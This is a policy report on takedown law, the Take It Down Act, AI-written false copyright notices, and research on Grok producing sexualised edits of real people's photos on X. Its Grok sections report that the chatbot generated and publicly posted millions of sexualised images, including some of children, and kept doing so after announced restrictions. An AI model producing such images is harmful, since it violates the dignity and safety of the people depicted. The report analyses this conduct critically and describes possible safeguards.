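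Generative AI makes it easy to write notices that look individual. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic complains of AI-written notices arriving in bulk at WordPress.com, its blogging service, and at the version of that service for large companies. In the second half of 2025, its staff handled 838 unusable reports from one copyright-monitoring firm, Enforcity. The reports concerned material that did not exist on Automattic's services, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms for each report, valid or not.

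This is one host's experience with a few senders, and it doesn't show how common AI-written notices have become. The notices didn't lead to any removals because there was nothing to remove, but Automattic's staff spent time on them that they could have spent on legitimate reports. A host with a 48-hour deadline for sexual images has little time for such distractions, and plausible false notices about real pages would be even worse.

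It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a false notice. A person has to sign each copyright notice, even if a machine produced it, and should in theory be liable if it is false. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* (2024) predicts that "probably not much" will happen, because courts have made bad notices so difficult to punish.

### The penalty for lying

Section 512(f), which makes people pay damages for knowingly false claims, should deter such notices. The difficulty is proving what the sender knew.

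In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the sender of a takedown notice needs only a sincere belief that the material infringes, and need not investigate fully. The same court later ruled in *Lenz v. Universal* that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. Universal had sent YouTube a notice to remove a short home video that Stephanie Lenz had posted of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The court kept the test of sincere belief, however, so a sender who considers fair use and honestly gets it wrong is not liable.

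The law professor Eric Goldman predicted that senders would escape liability by testifying, "I thought about it and decided it probably didn't apply." His blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* describes an August 2026 ruling that came close to that prediction. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, had posted clips of local government meetings. The public-access television station that recorded the meetings sent notices against 15 clips, and YouTube disabled the group's account just before a local election.

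Before sending the notices, a station employee read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He decided that some of the group's videos might be fair use, and targeted only those that reproduced the station's recordings without editing or commentary. The court found this sufficient, adding that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". It also held that if the station had considered fair use, it would not matter whether it wanted to censor the group. EFF, which represented Channel 781 and plans to appeal, calls this "an alarmingly low bar" in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026).

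The ruling matters most where fair use is in dispute. The man who sold the Monitori takedown could hardly claim he sincerely believed he owned the videos. In cases like his, the main obstacles are finding the sender and paying for a lawsuit. Even a successful claim under section 512(f) brings only money. A federal court in Texas confirmed in September 2026 that the section does not authorise an injunction, so nobody can use it to stop a false notice quickly.

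Some claims succeed. In October 2025 a Florida court ruled against a seller who had relied only on his suppliers' word when he swore in a counter-notice that his book listing was lawful. The court called this wilful blindness. The same reasoning might apply to someone who lets an AI send notices without ever checking them, though the Florida case involved a false counter-notice and no AI.

Urban and colleagues want Congress to make false notices riskier to send by lowering the standard of proof and raising the penalty. They also want to reduce hosts' fear of enormous damages for infringement, which would lower *L* in the removal model and give hosts less reason to remove doubtful material. Neither change would affect complaints about sexual images under the 2025 Take It Down Act, which has no counter-notice procedure and no equivalent of section 512(f).

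### What copyright owners reply

Copyright owners object that a few shocking cases are weak evidence about billions of ordinary notices, and most notices seem to be sound. More than two-thirds of the requests in Urban and colleagues' main sample targeted file-sharing and file-search sites, where infringement is common. Google refused to act on only about 3% of the addresses reported to its search engine in 2025. The largest sender, Link-Busters, reported 3.2 billion addresses for book publishers. According to TorrentFreak, it has a good record because it concentrates on a small group of sites that mostly offer pirated books.

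Hosts' acceptance rates are weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* shows that Bing accepted requests to remove 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses it processed in the first half of 2026. A rate that high could mean that nearly all the notices were valid, or that the company removed nearly everything to avoid trouble. The total also excludes requests that Microsoft rejected in a preliminary check.

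For many copyright owners, the larger problem is that the same works keep reappearing. About 35% of the addresses reported to Google in 2025 were not yet in its search index. Many belonged to new copies of known pirate sites, and the senders' software had found or predicted the addresses before Google indexed them. Google blocks such addresses in advance, but the sites can keep creating more.

Pirates also abuse the counter-notice. One copyright owner told Urban and colleagues that it had received seven counter-notices in two years, after sending Google nearly 9,000 notices. Five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the owner would never sue them in those countries. Making it easier for uploaders to restore material would help these sites as well as Monitori.

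This is a good reason to be careful with counter-notices, but it doesn't justify weak penalties for false ownership claims. A company that reports pirated books accurately has little to fear from strong penalties, even if it sends millions of notices a day. For such a sender *p* is close to 1, and the host can reasonably remove the links without checking each one. The host should be more careful when an unknown account claims to own a newspaper's investigation.

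## The Take It Down Act and its 48-hour deadline

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, gives people like Ruth a removal procedure that does not depend on copyright. It immediately made publishing intimate pictures without consent a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up the procedure.

### Which platforms the Act covers

The Act covers websites, online services and apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for users' own material, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio files, or publish or host non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Social networks easily meet the first condition. The second covers a site that specialises in fake nudes, even if its owner picks every image. Nonprofit organisations have the same duties as companies. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the American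 adult industry, advises in its *Reminder* to members that any site with user uploads should assume the Act applies.

The Act exempts broadband providers and email services. It also exempts sites that consist mainly of material chosen by the operator, if any chat or comments are incidental to that material. This would normally exempt a newspaper's own website, but not the social network where it posts its stories.

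A search engine may not count as a forum under the Act because it mostly links to other people's pages, though Google Search offers a removal form anyway. The Act has no exemption for encrypted messaging apps, but a company that can't read its users' messages can't search them for a picture. The removal duty covers only pictures and videos, so it doesn't appear to extend to models or adapters that can produce them.

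### From the request to the removal

Ruth's request must be in writing, with her signature, her contact details and enough information to find the picture. She must also state briefly that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and include any information that would help the platform check this. Someone she authorises can send the request for her. She has to be identifiable in the picture, but a birthmark can be enough if her face isn't visible.

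The platform doesn't have to work out whether the picture is fake, because the Act covers both authentic pictures and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. The definition excludes obvious fakes, such as a crude collage.

Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the picture "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours. This is not especially fast, since X took about 20 hours to act on copyright notices in the 2024 audit.

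Within the same period, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is unclear what counts as reasonable efforts. The word "identical" is also a problem, because a slightly cropped copy of Ruth's picture is arguably a different picture. Image fingerprints can catch many altered copies, but the Act doesn't require platforms to use them. It also doesn't expressly require platforms to block later uploads of the picture, so if it reappears the next month, Ruth may have to send another request.

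The Act differs from the copyright procedure in several other ways:

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person pictured or someone she authorises |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| Other copies | No duty to search | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies |
| Telling the uploader | Needed for full protection from liability | Not required |
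| Counter-notice | Yes | No |
| Knowingly false complaint | Sender owes damages | No penalty in the Act |
| Ignoring a valid complaint | Loss of safe harbour if the owner sues | Federal enforcement, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

The Act also protects platforms that remove too much. A platform isn't liable for taking down a picture in good faith if the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Most hosts already limit their liability to users through their terms of service, so this protection may matter less than it seems to.

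The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has asked platforms for more than the statute requires. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told large platforms they should give each request an identifying number and explain any refusal. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that the agency also wants platforms to accept requests from people without an account. The FTC encourages platforms to share fingerprints of removed pictures with services such as StopNCII so other platforms can recognise the same files.

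These requests would help with some of the problems victims described to Li and colleagues, such as filing the same report repeatedly and getting no explanation. But a platform that ignores the guidance has not necessarily broken the law. The Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a company could argue that an occasional late removal isn't a violation. The Act also doesn't specify whether ten late removals count as one violation or ten.

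### The criminal offence

The crime is harder to establish than the right to removal. For a fake picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it online without her consent. They must also show that she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it was meant to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm.

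For authentic pictures of adults, the test depends partly on whether the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person pictured expected privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. Agreeing to pose for a picture or sending it to a partner does not count as agreeing to its publication. For pictures of minors, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. Separate laws cover child sexual abuse material.

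The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three years if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a picture is also a crime, with slightly lower maximum sentences for threats involving fakes. Courts must order convicted offenders to compensate victims and to forfeit the material, any proceeds and any personal property they used to commit the offence.

The offence covers publishing a picture or threatening to publish one, but not making one. If one of Ruth's pupils makes a fake nude of her and keeps it on his phone, he has not committed this offence. The Berkman Klein Center white paper calls this a loophole and points out that the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia have also made it a crime to create such images.

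### Enforcement by the FTC

In the week before the deadline, Ferguson sent reminders from the FTC to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. When the removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. Victims still need to ask the platform to remove the pictures, because the FTC says only platforms can do so.

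The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The agency told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform without a removal process, and gave it 48 hours to make contact about a plan to comply. The agency stressed that this was not a formal finding.

These letters test how far the Act reaches. Researchers at the Berkman Klein Center think it's unclear whether its definition of a platform covers companies that build image generators but don't present themselves as hosts of users' material. Even if the definition covers a nudify service, the service could comply by adding a form for removal requests and honouring them, while continuing to make fake nudes. If it delivers each picture privately to the customer, the victim may never have anything to report. Stopping the tools requires a different kind of law, such as Minnesota's ban.

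The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026. On September 23 it was still asking the public for reports, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Its closest case, brought in October, was against a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail over intimate pictures. The FTC (2026) accuses the firm of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

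There also seem to be no published totals for complaints to the FTC or figures on how often platforms meet the deadline. The Act doesn't require platforms to cover intimate images in their transparency reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lack of lawsuits means that platforms are complying or that the FTC has been slow to act against those that aren't.

### Whether people can find the forms

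The best public evidence on compliance comes from Indicator, a news site that reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19. By the deadline, it had found some way to report AI-made intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store, and Apple did not answer Indicator's questions.

The reporting forms varied a lot. X had added an option that named the Act, under a heading for private or non-consensual content. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and appeared to require an account, which would force a victim to join the network to get her picture removed. Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. On Instagram, a small note at the bottom of the reporting screen led to a separate form outside the app. Roblox told Indicator that a new tool would be available from May 19.

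Indicator looked for forms but did not test what happens after someone submits one. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 audit of X since the deadline took effect. Repeating it would show much more directly whether the Act works.

Victims also have to find the forms. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the forms down in search results. Some of those services don't specialise in AI-made images. Indicator adds that many of the pictures circulate in private groups, in disappearing messages that the victim can't see.

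### Seizures and prosecutions

Prosecutors have been more visible than the FTC. In June 2026 the Justice Department used the Act's forfeiture powers to seize two domains, CFake and SOCFake, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the Act. The sites now display a law-enforcement notice.

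According to French investigators, CFake had about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people and drew 4 million views a month. In the site's terms, the operators invited unhappy celebrities to contact them, then asked why they felt disadvantaged when almost every other female celebrity was there too. Notices would have achieved little against these operators. The seizure affected everything on the two domains at once, but it took cooperation between several countries. Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France, where police arrested an alleged administrator in Nice on June 10. Seizing a domain also doesn't delete the files, and anyone with a copy can publish it at a new address.

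In September a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he harassed several women with threats and with both real and AI-made sexual images. He also posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. A single offence under the Act carries at most three years, so most of the sentence probably reflects his other crimes.

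By July the Justice Department had successfully prosecuted three such cases, all against men who had targeted more than one woman, according to a Court Watch report summarised in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubts that the Act will do as much about isolated abuse, such as a single fake nude made by a classmate or former boyfriend. Federal prosecutors can take only a small share of those cases, so most victims will depend on the removal procedure.

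### What happened on three forums

A criminal law could also discourage people from posting. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) looked for this effect and found that posting mostly increased.

Researchers studied two events in the spring of 2025. On April 28 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. On May 5 the website MrDeepfakes closed after its supplier cut it off. Nobody has established whether the vote prompted the supplier's decision. Because the events were a week apart, the researchers treated them as one shock.

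They then counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board. They did not name the other two, to avoid sending visitors there.

They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each site, they found a weighted mix of the sections for other kinds of pornography (say, 60% of one and 40% of another) that had closely tracked the deepfake section before April 28. They assumed that the deepfake section would otherwise have kept following this mix. The estimated effect is the gap between the number of posts predicted by the mix and the actual number after April 28.

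To check whether such a gap could be a coincidence, they repeated the exercise for the other sections, as if each had received the shock. If the deepfake section breaks from its earlier pattern more sharply than any of the 26 others, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
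| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The increase on Site A is large compared with its deepfake section's average of about 1,500 posts a week over the whole period. The drop in celebrity posts on Site B was small enough that it could be due to chance. 4chan had the biggest increase but the weakest statistical support, because there were only nine other sections to compare it with. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the House vote.

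4chan's section is for requests. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts there, and in 86.1% of them the poster asked for a fake sexual image of a real person. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

This is good evidence that the vote and the closure didn't reduce posting on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they increased it. Posts on Site A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to new British online-safety rules. AI tools were also improving and spreading during this period, which would raise the number of AI-made fakes relative to other pornography even without the Act. A comparison with sections that have little to do with AI can't separate this trend from the effects of the vote and the closure.

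The researchers conclude that users moved from one site to another, and some surely did. But Site A gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or roughly 2,600 over the 23 weeks after the vote, while earlier research had counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The Site A figure may count some people twice, because anyone who returned after two months without posting was "newly active". Former spectators may also have started posting. Even so, displaced MrDeepfakes posters probably explain only part of the growth.

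Displacement has happened before. MrDeepfakes appeared a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on two large sex-advertising sites that closed that year, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Advertisements on foreign sites rose significantly within months.

The study does not test the 48-hour rule, because its data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the removal duty began. But the three sites give some idea of how much difference the rule could make. Site A has no formal way to request removals, appears to ignore copyright notices, and seems to run on infrastructure in Belize. Site B keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host, so it might respond to a request. 4chan explains how to submit a Take It Down request, but its posts disappear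 within days, so by the time it acts, the post may be gone and people may have saved the picture.

### The dispute over false requests

Critics of the Act include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for people whose intimate images were shared without their consent. It warns that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". It also objects that people may have no remedy when a platform removes their lawful pictures in good faith.

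Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She is particularly worried about false requests targeting trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech the government dislikes. President Trump added to the concern about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind".

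The $53,088 penalty gives a platform a financial reason to delete doubtful material, as the earlier calculation showed. Suppose a performer posts her own videos, and a stranger asks the platform to remove them, claiming to represent her. The platform can tell that the videos are sexual but not whether the stranger is lying. If it removes them, the Act gives the performer no formal way to get them restored and no claim against the stranger, though the platform could still offer an appeal.

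The risk to ordinary political speech seems smaller than with copyright. A dishonest copyright complaint can target almost any article, because a moderator can't easily tell who wrote it. A Take It Down request is valid only against an intimate picture of an identifiable person, and a moderator can usually see that a news article doesn't contain one. This protects journalists only if someone checks the article, which may not happen on a platform that handles requests automatically to meet the deadline. Sexual satire and news reports with intimate pictures are more exposed. The removal section has no exception for matters of public concern, although the criminal offence does.

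Critics also disagree about whether the Act covers too much or too little. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative objects to the exemption for sites whose operators select the content, because victims can't use the takedown procedure there. The exemption doesn't apply to sites that regularly publish non-consensual images, but it could still apply to a site that publishes one such picture among thousands of other items.

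Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X, while vulnerable companies rush to show that they are trying to comply. The Act makes this possible because it puts the FTC in charge of enforcement and gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. X did receive one of the reminder letters, but there is no known lawsuit against any platform yet, so we can't judge whether the FTC treats companies differently.

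Supporters compare the Act with what victims had before. Researchers at the Berkman Klein Center criticise parts of the Act but call the 48-hour deadline, the duty to remove copies and the requirement for a plain-language explanation important wins that survivors had long sought. Ferguson argues that anyone can become a target in the age of AI, and that the public now has recourse. Meta told Indicator that it supports the Act and had complied for several months before the compliance deadline. Its support is some evidence that the duty is workable for a very large company, but little evidence about the burden on a small forum with volunteer moderators.

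There is also a reasonable case for leaving out a counter-notice like the one in copyright law. With one, Ruth would have to sue to keep her picture down once an abuser objected, which would be a terrible rule for intimate images.

But this argument doesn't justify having no penalty for lying. Congress could make people who knowingly send false requests pay damages, and could require platforms to hear appeals while the material stays down. Neither change would delay removal for honest victims. The performer would still lose income while she waited for her appeal, but she would have a way to get her videos back. Experience with copyright notices suggests that the penalty would deter some liars but few anonymous ones.

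### The NO FAKES Act

The Take It Down Act doesn't cover fakes that aren't sexual. If someone clones Ruth's voice and posts a recording in which she seems to insult her pupils, she could lose her job, but she can't use the 48-hour procedure. The proposed NO FAKES Act would extend removal notices to unauthorised AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness.

Such notices would be harder to judge than requests about intimate images. Very few people have a legitimate reason to publish a realistic fake nude of a teacher, but there are many legitimate reasons to imitate a politician's voice, including satire. A moderator would have to consider what a cloned recording is for, as well as whether the person imitated agreed to it. A politician could also report a genuine recording as a fake.

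Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee has approved a bill to create a reporting system for AI deepfakes. The bill appears to be the NO FAKES Act. A few senators raised similar concerns about its effect on free speech but said they believed they could resolve the problems before a full Senate vote. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that either chamber had passed it.

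## Grok on X, where the host also makes the images

Congress wrote both the copyright takedown procedure and the Take It Down Act for hosts that store other people's pictures. On X, the host's own chatbot, Grok, can both make a picture and publish it. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which belongs to the same group as X.

### From the launch to the investigations

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. Users mention its account in a public post, and it replies in the same thread. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter real photographs by mentioning Grok, according to Newswav. Many users asked for pictures of women undressed or in sexual poses, and some asked for the same with pictures of children. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by January 3, Grok's account had posted a message about "lapses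 in safeguards".

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29 and January 9. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of 4.6 million is about 3 million images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

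In a sample this large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The choice of what to count matters far more. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) put the share at no less than 41%, or at least 1.8 million images in nine days, but it counted only images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million over a slightly longer period, so the two estimates are closer than they appear from the percentages alone.

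CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether the people pictured had agreed to the edits, so the 3 million figure is not a count of non-consensual images.

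X restricted the feature in stages. On January 9 it limited image editing to paying users, who could still undress people in images. Futurism notes that the web version of Grok still produced such images for free. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer let anyone, paying or not, put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images altogether in countries where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

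By then France, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, according to TechSpot. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

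The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

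The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, 2026, and Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American government to enforce the Act less strictly. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has also announced it will join Musk's attempt to overturn a separate €120 million fine on X over transparency rules.

Private lawsuits may be more expensive. A court filing by Minnesota's attorney general lists a class action by five children, two suits by families in Arkansas and one by a British member of parliament. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

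### Making and publishing in one step

Before Grok, publishing a fake nude of someone like Ruth took several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four: find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it elsewhere. On X, somebody can reply to a photograph that Ruth posted herself and ask Grok to change it, and Grok replies with the result in a public post.

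A notice therefore always comes after publication. Even if X deleted the picture within a minute of Ruth's complaint, people following the thread might already have seen or saved it. The same user could then ask for another, which would have a new fingerprint. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have published about 550,000 more sexualised images during a 48-hour removal period.

X also knows much more about these pictures than a host usually does. It has the original photograph, the request, the name of the account that made the request and the resulting picture, which it knows is fake. It can't be sure whether Ruth consented, but a stranger's request to undress her is a good reason to refuse. X has this information before anybody else sees the picture, whereas a moderator who receives a notice has to reconstruct it afterwards. In the 2024 audit, X removed none of the 25 pictures that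 researchers reported through notices about nudity.

### What Grok published after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, after X had announced its January restrictions. X had refused their request under EU law for research access, so they used ten of their own accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times, collecting about twenty of the latest conversations on each visit. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

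The researchers gathered 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures could still be retrieved for 50,041. The researchers used Qwen3.5, an AI model that can process text and images, to find conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok produced one. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. To limit how many people had to look at the pictures, a single reviewer checked all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

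The true share could be higher. Some of the missing pictures may have been among the worst, since X may have deleted them for breaking its rules. The model also missed some cases. In a test on 200 conversations labelled by three people, its results imply about one miss among the 100 it had not flagged. If it missed 1% of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full set, the total would rise to about 2,000, or 4%. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss, and the reviewer could also have confirmed some cases wrongly. The three labellers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

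The posts don't show whether the person pictured had agreed to the edit, so Fontana and colleagues used the phrasing of each request as a guide. In 57 cases users wrote as if they were the person pictured, and in the other 1,469 they referred to somebody else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the share to 2.94%. The phrasing can't establish whether the person consented in any individual case, because users can lie about who is in a picture, and some may have a friend's permission.

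This 3% can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. They have no equivalent data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether abuse fell. But they found cases throughout the five weeks they studied, even though X had promised in January that Grok's account would stop putting real people in revealing clothing.

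Most cases targeted one person, and about 81% of the people shown looked feminine. The AI model classed 22.7% of these people as private individuals, though it identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time. About 42% of the cases involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body. Many of the others might fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers only intimate pictures, so some victims could not rely on its 48-hour deadline even after finding the post.

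### Acting on accounts and on the generator

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The last column of the table shows how many cases came after a user's first one.

| Users | Number of users | Confirmed cases | Cases after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 0 |
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 300 |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 548 | 387 |
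| Total | 839 | 1,526 | 687 |

If X had stopped each user from generating images after that user's first confirmed case, it could have prevented up to 687 (45%) of the cases in the sample. Blocking nine of those users at that point would have prevented 300. Under an ordinary notice procedure, someone would have had to find and report each of the 309 posts containing those nine users' pictures, and X would have had to remove them one at a time.

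The benefit could be larger than the sample suggests, because the sample contains only some of Grok's conversations and a user who appears once may have made many other requests. But blocked users can open new accounts, although this costs more if image editing requires a subscription. False complaints are less of a problem than usual because X can check what the user asked for and what Grok produced. xAI has begun suing users who it says got around Grok's safeguards, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but switching off their access would be faster.

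Blocking repeat requesters would leave the other 55% of cases, because each user's first picture would still appear. X has to act on the generator to prevent those. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking every picture before Grok posts it. The check should cover the original photograph, the whole conversation and the result together, because an edit that sounds harmless may be abusive when applied to a particular picture.

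Their data give a rough idea of how such a check would affect honest users. If X had withheld every picture that Qwen3.5 flagged, it would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases, though not any that the model missed. It would also have withheld 1,117 pictures that the human reviewer did not confirm, or about 2.3% of the rest. A real filter would probably do worse, since people would look for ways around it. Still, wrongly withholding a picture usually does little harm because the user can ask for a different one, whereas a wrongful takedown removes something that a person has already published and that others may be discussing.

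A check of this kind has to cover every version of Grok. X applied the January restrictions to Grok's account on the social network, but the app and the website continued to produce similar images. The check also needs people to maintain it. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

### From removing pictures to banning tools

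X could adopt these measures voluntarily, but some legislators no longer want to leave the decision to companies. Texas took a cautious step in 2025 with a law that makes the owner of a website or app liable for a nudified picture if the owner knew that the person had not consented, or failed to remove the picture promptly after learning of it (Fortune, 2026). Liability therefore still depends partly on notices.

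Minnesota's law forbids companies to let users create a realistic picture of an identifiable person's intimate parts if the original picture did not show them. The governor signed it on May 7, 2026, after only one legislator voted against it. A company could face a $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use, according to MPR News (2026), and the person pictured can sue. The law exempts tools that require technical skill, which presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software.

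xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and covers too much lawful expression. The company also says that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) replies that the law regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says, and that any speech belongs to Grok's users instead of xAI. It adds that the Constitution doesn't protect child sexual abuse material, obscenity or non-consensual sexual images. To defeat the whole law before the state enforces it, xAI would have to show that a substantial share of what it forbids is protected speech.

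The state's claim that it regulates only conduct is debatable, because the law defines the forbidden feature by the pictures it produces. Its point that many of those pictures have no constitutional protection is stronger. The state also argues that the law spares parody, because it applies only if a reasonable person would believe the body part was real. But the law would still cover a realistic edit that an adult requests of her own photograph, so Techdirt's objection about consensual edits is a good one. Legislators could add an exception for consent, but the company would then have to find out whether the consent was genuine.

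The courts have not yet settled these arguments. On September 4, Judge Frank left the law in force without discussing whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law while the case continues, so for now xAI can offer image editing in Minnesota without risking the penalty.

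The EU's ban, an addition to its AI Act, took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

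According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to apps built for nudification and to general systems that a company sells without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by showing that its image generator has other uses.

While lawmakers were negotiating the ban, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that nobody can guarantee users won't get around a safeguard, and that making providers liable for every conceivable misuse would cause serious problems. The requirement for "reasonable" measures partly addresses this objection, but companies and regulators will now have to work out what is reasonable. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan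 samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not vigorously enforced the ones it had. This criticism is fair in the case of Grok, since the Commission could already act against X under the Digital Services Act. It is less convincing for separate nudification apps because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the Act applies to AI tools inside the platforms it covers but may not apply to an app that makes pictures and leaves the customer to post them elsewhere.

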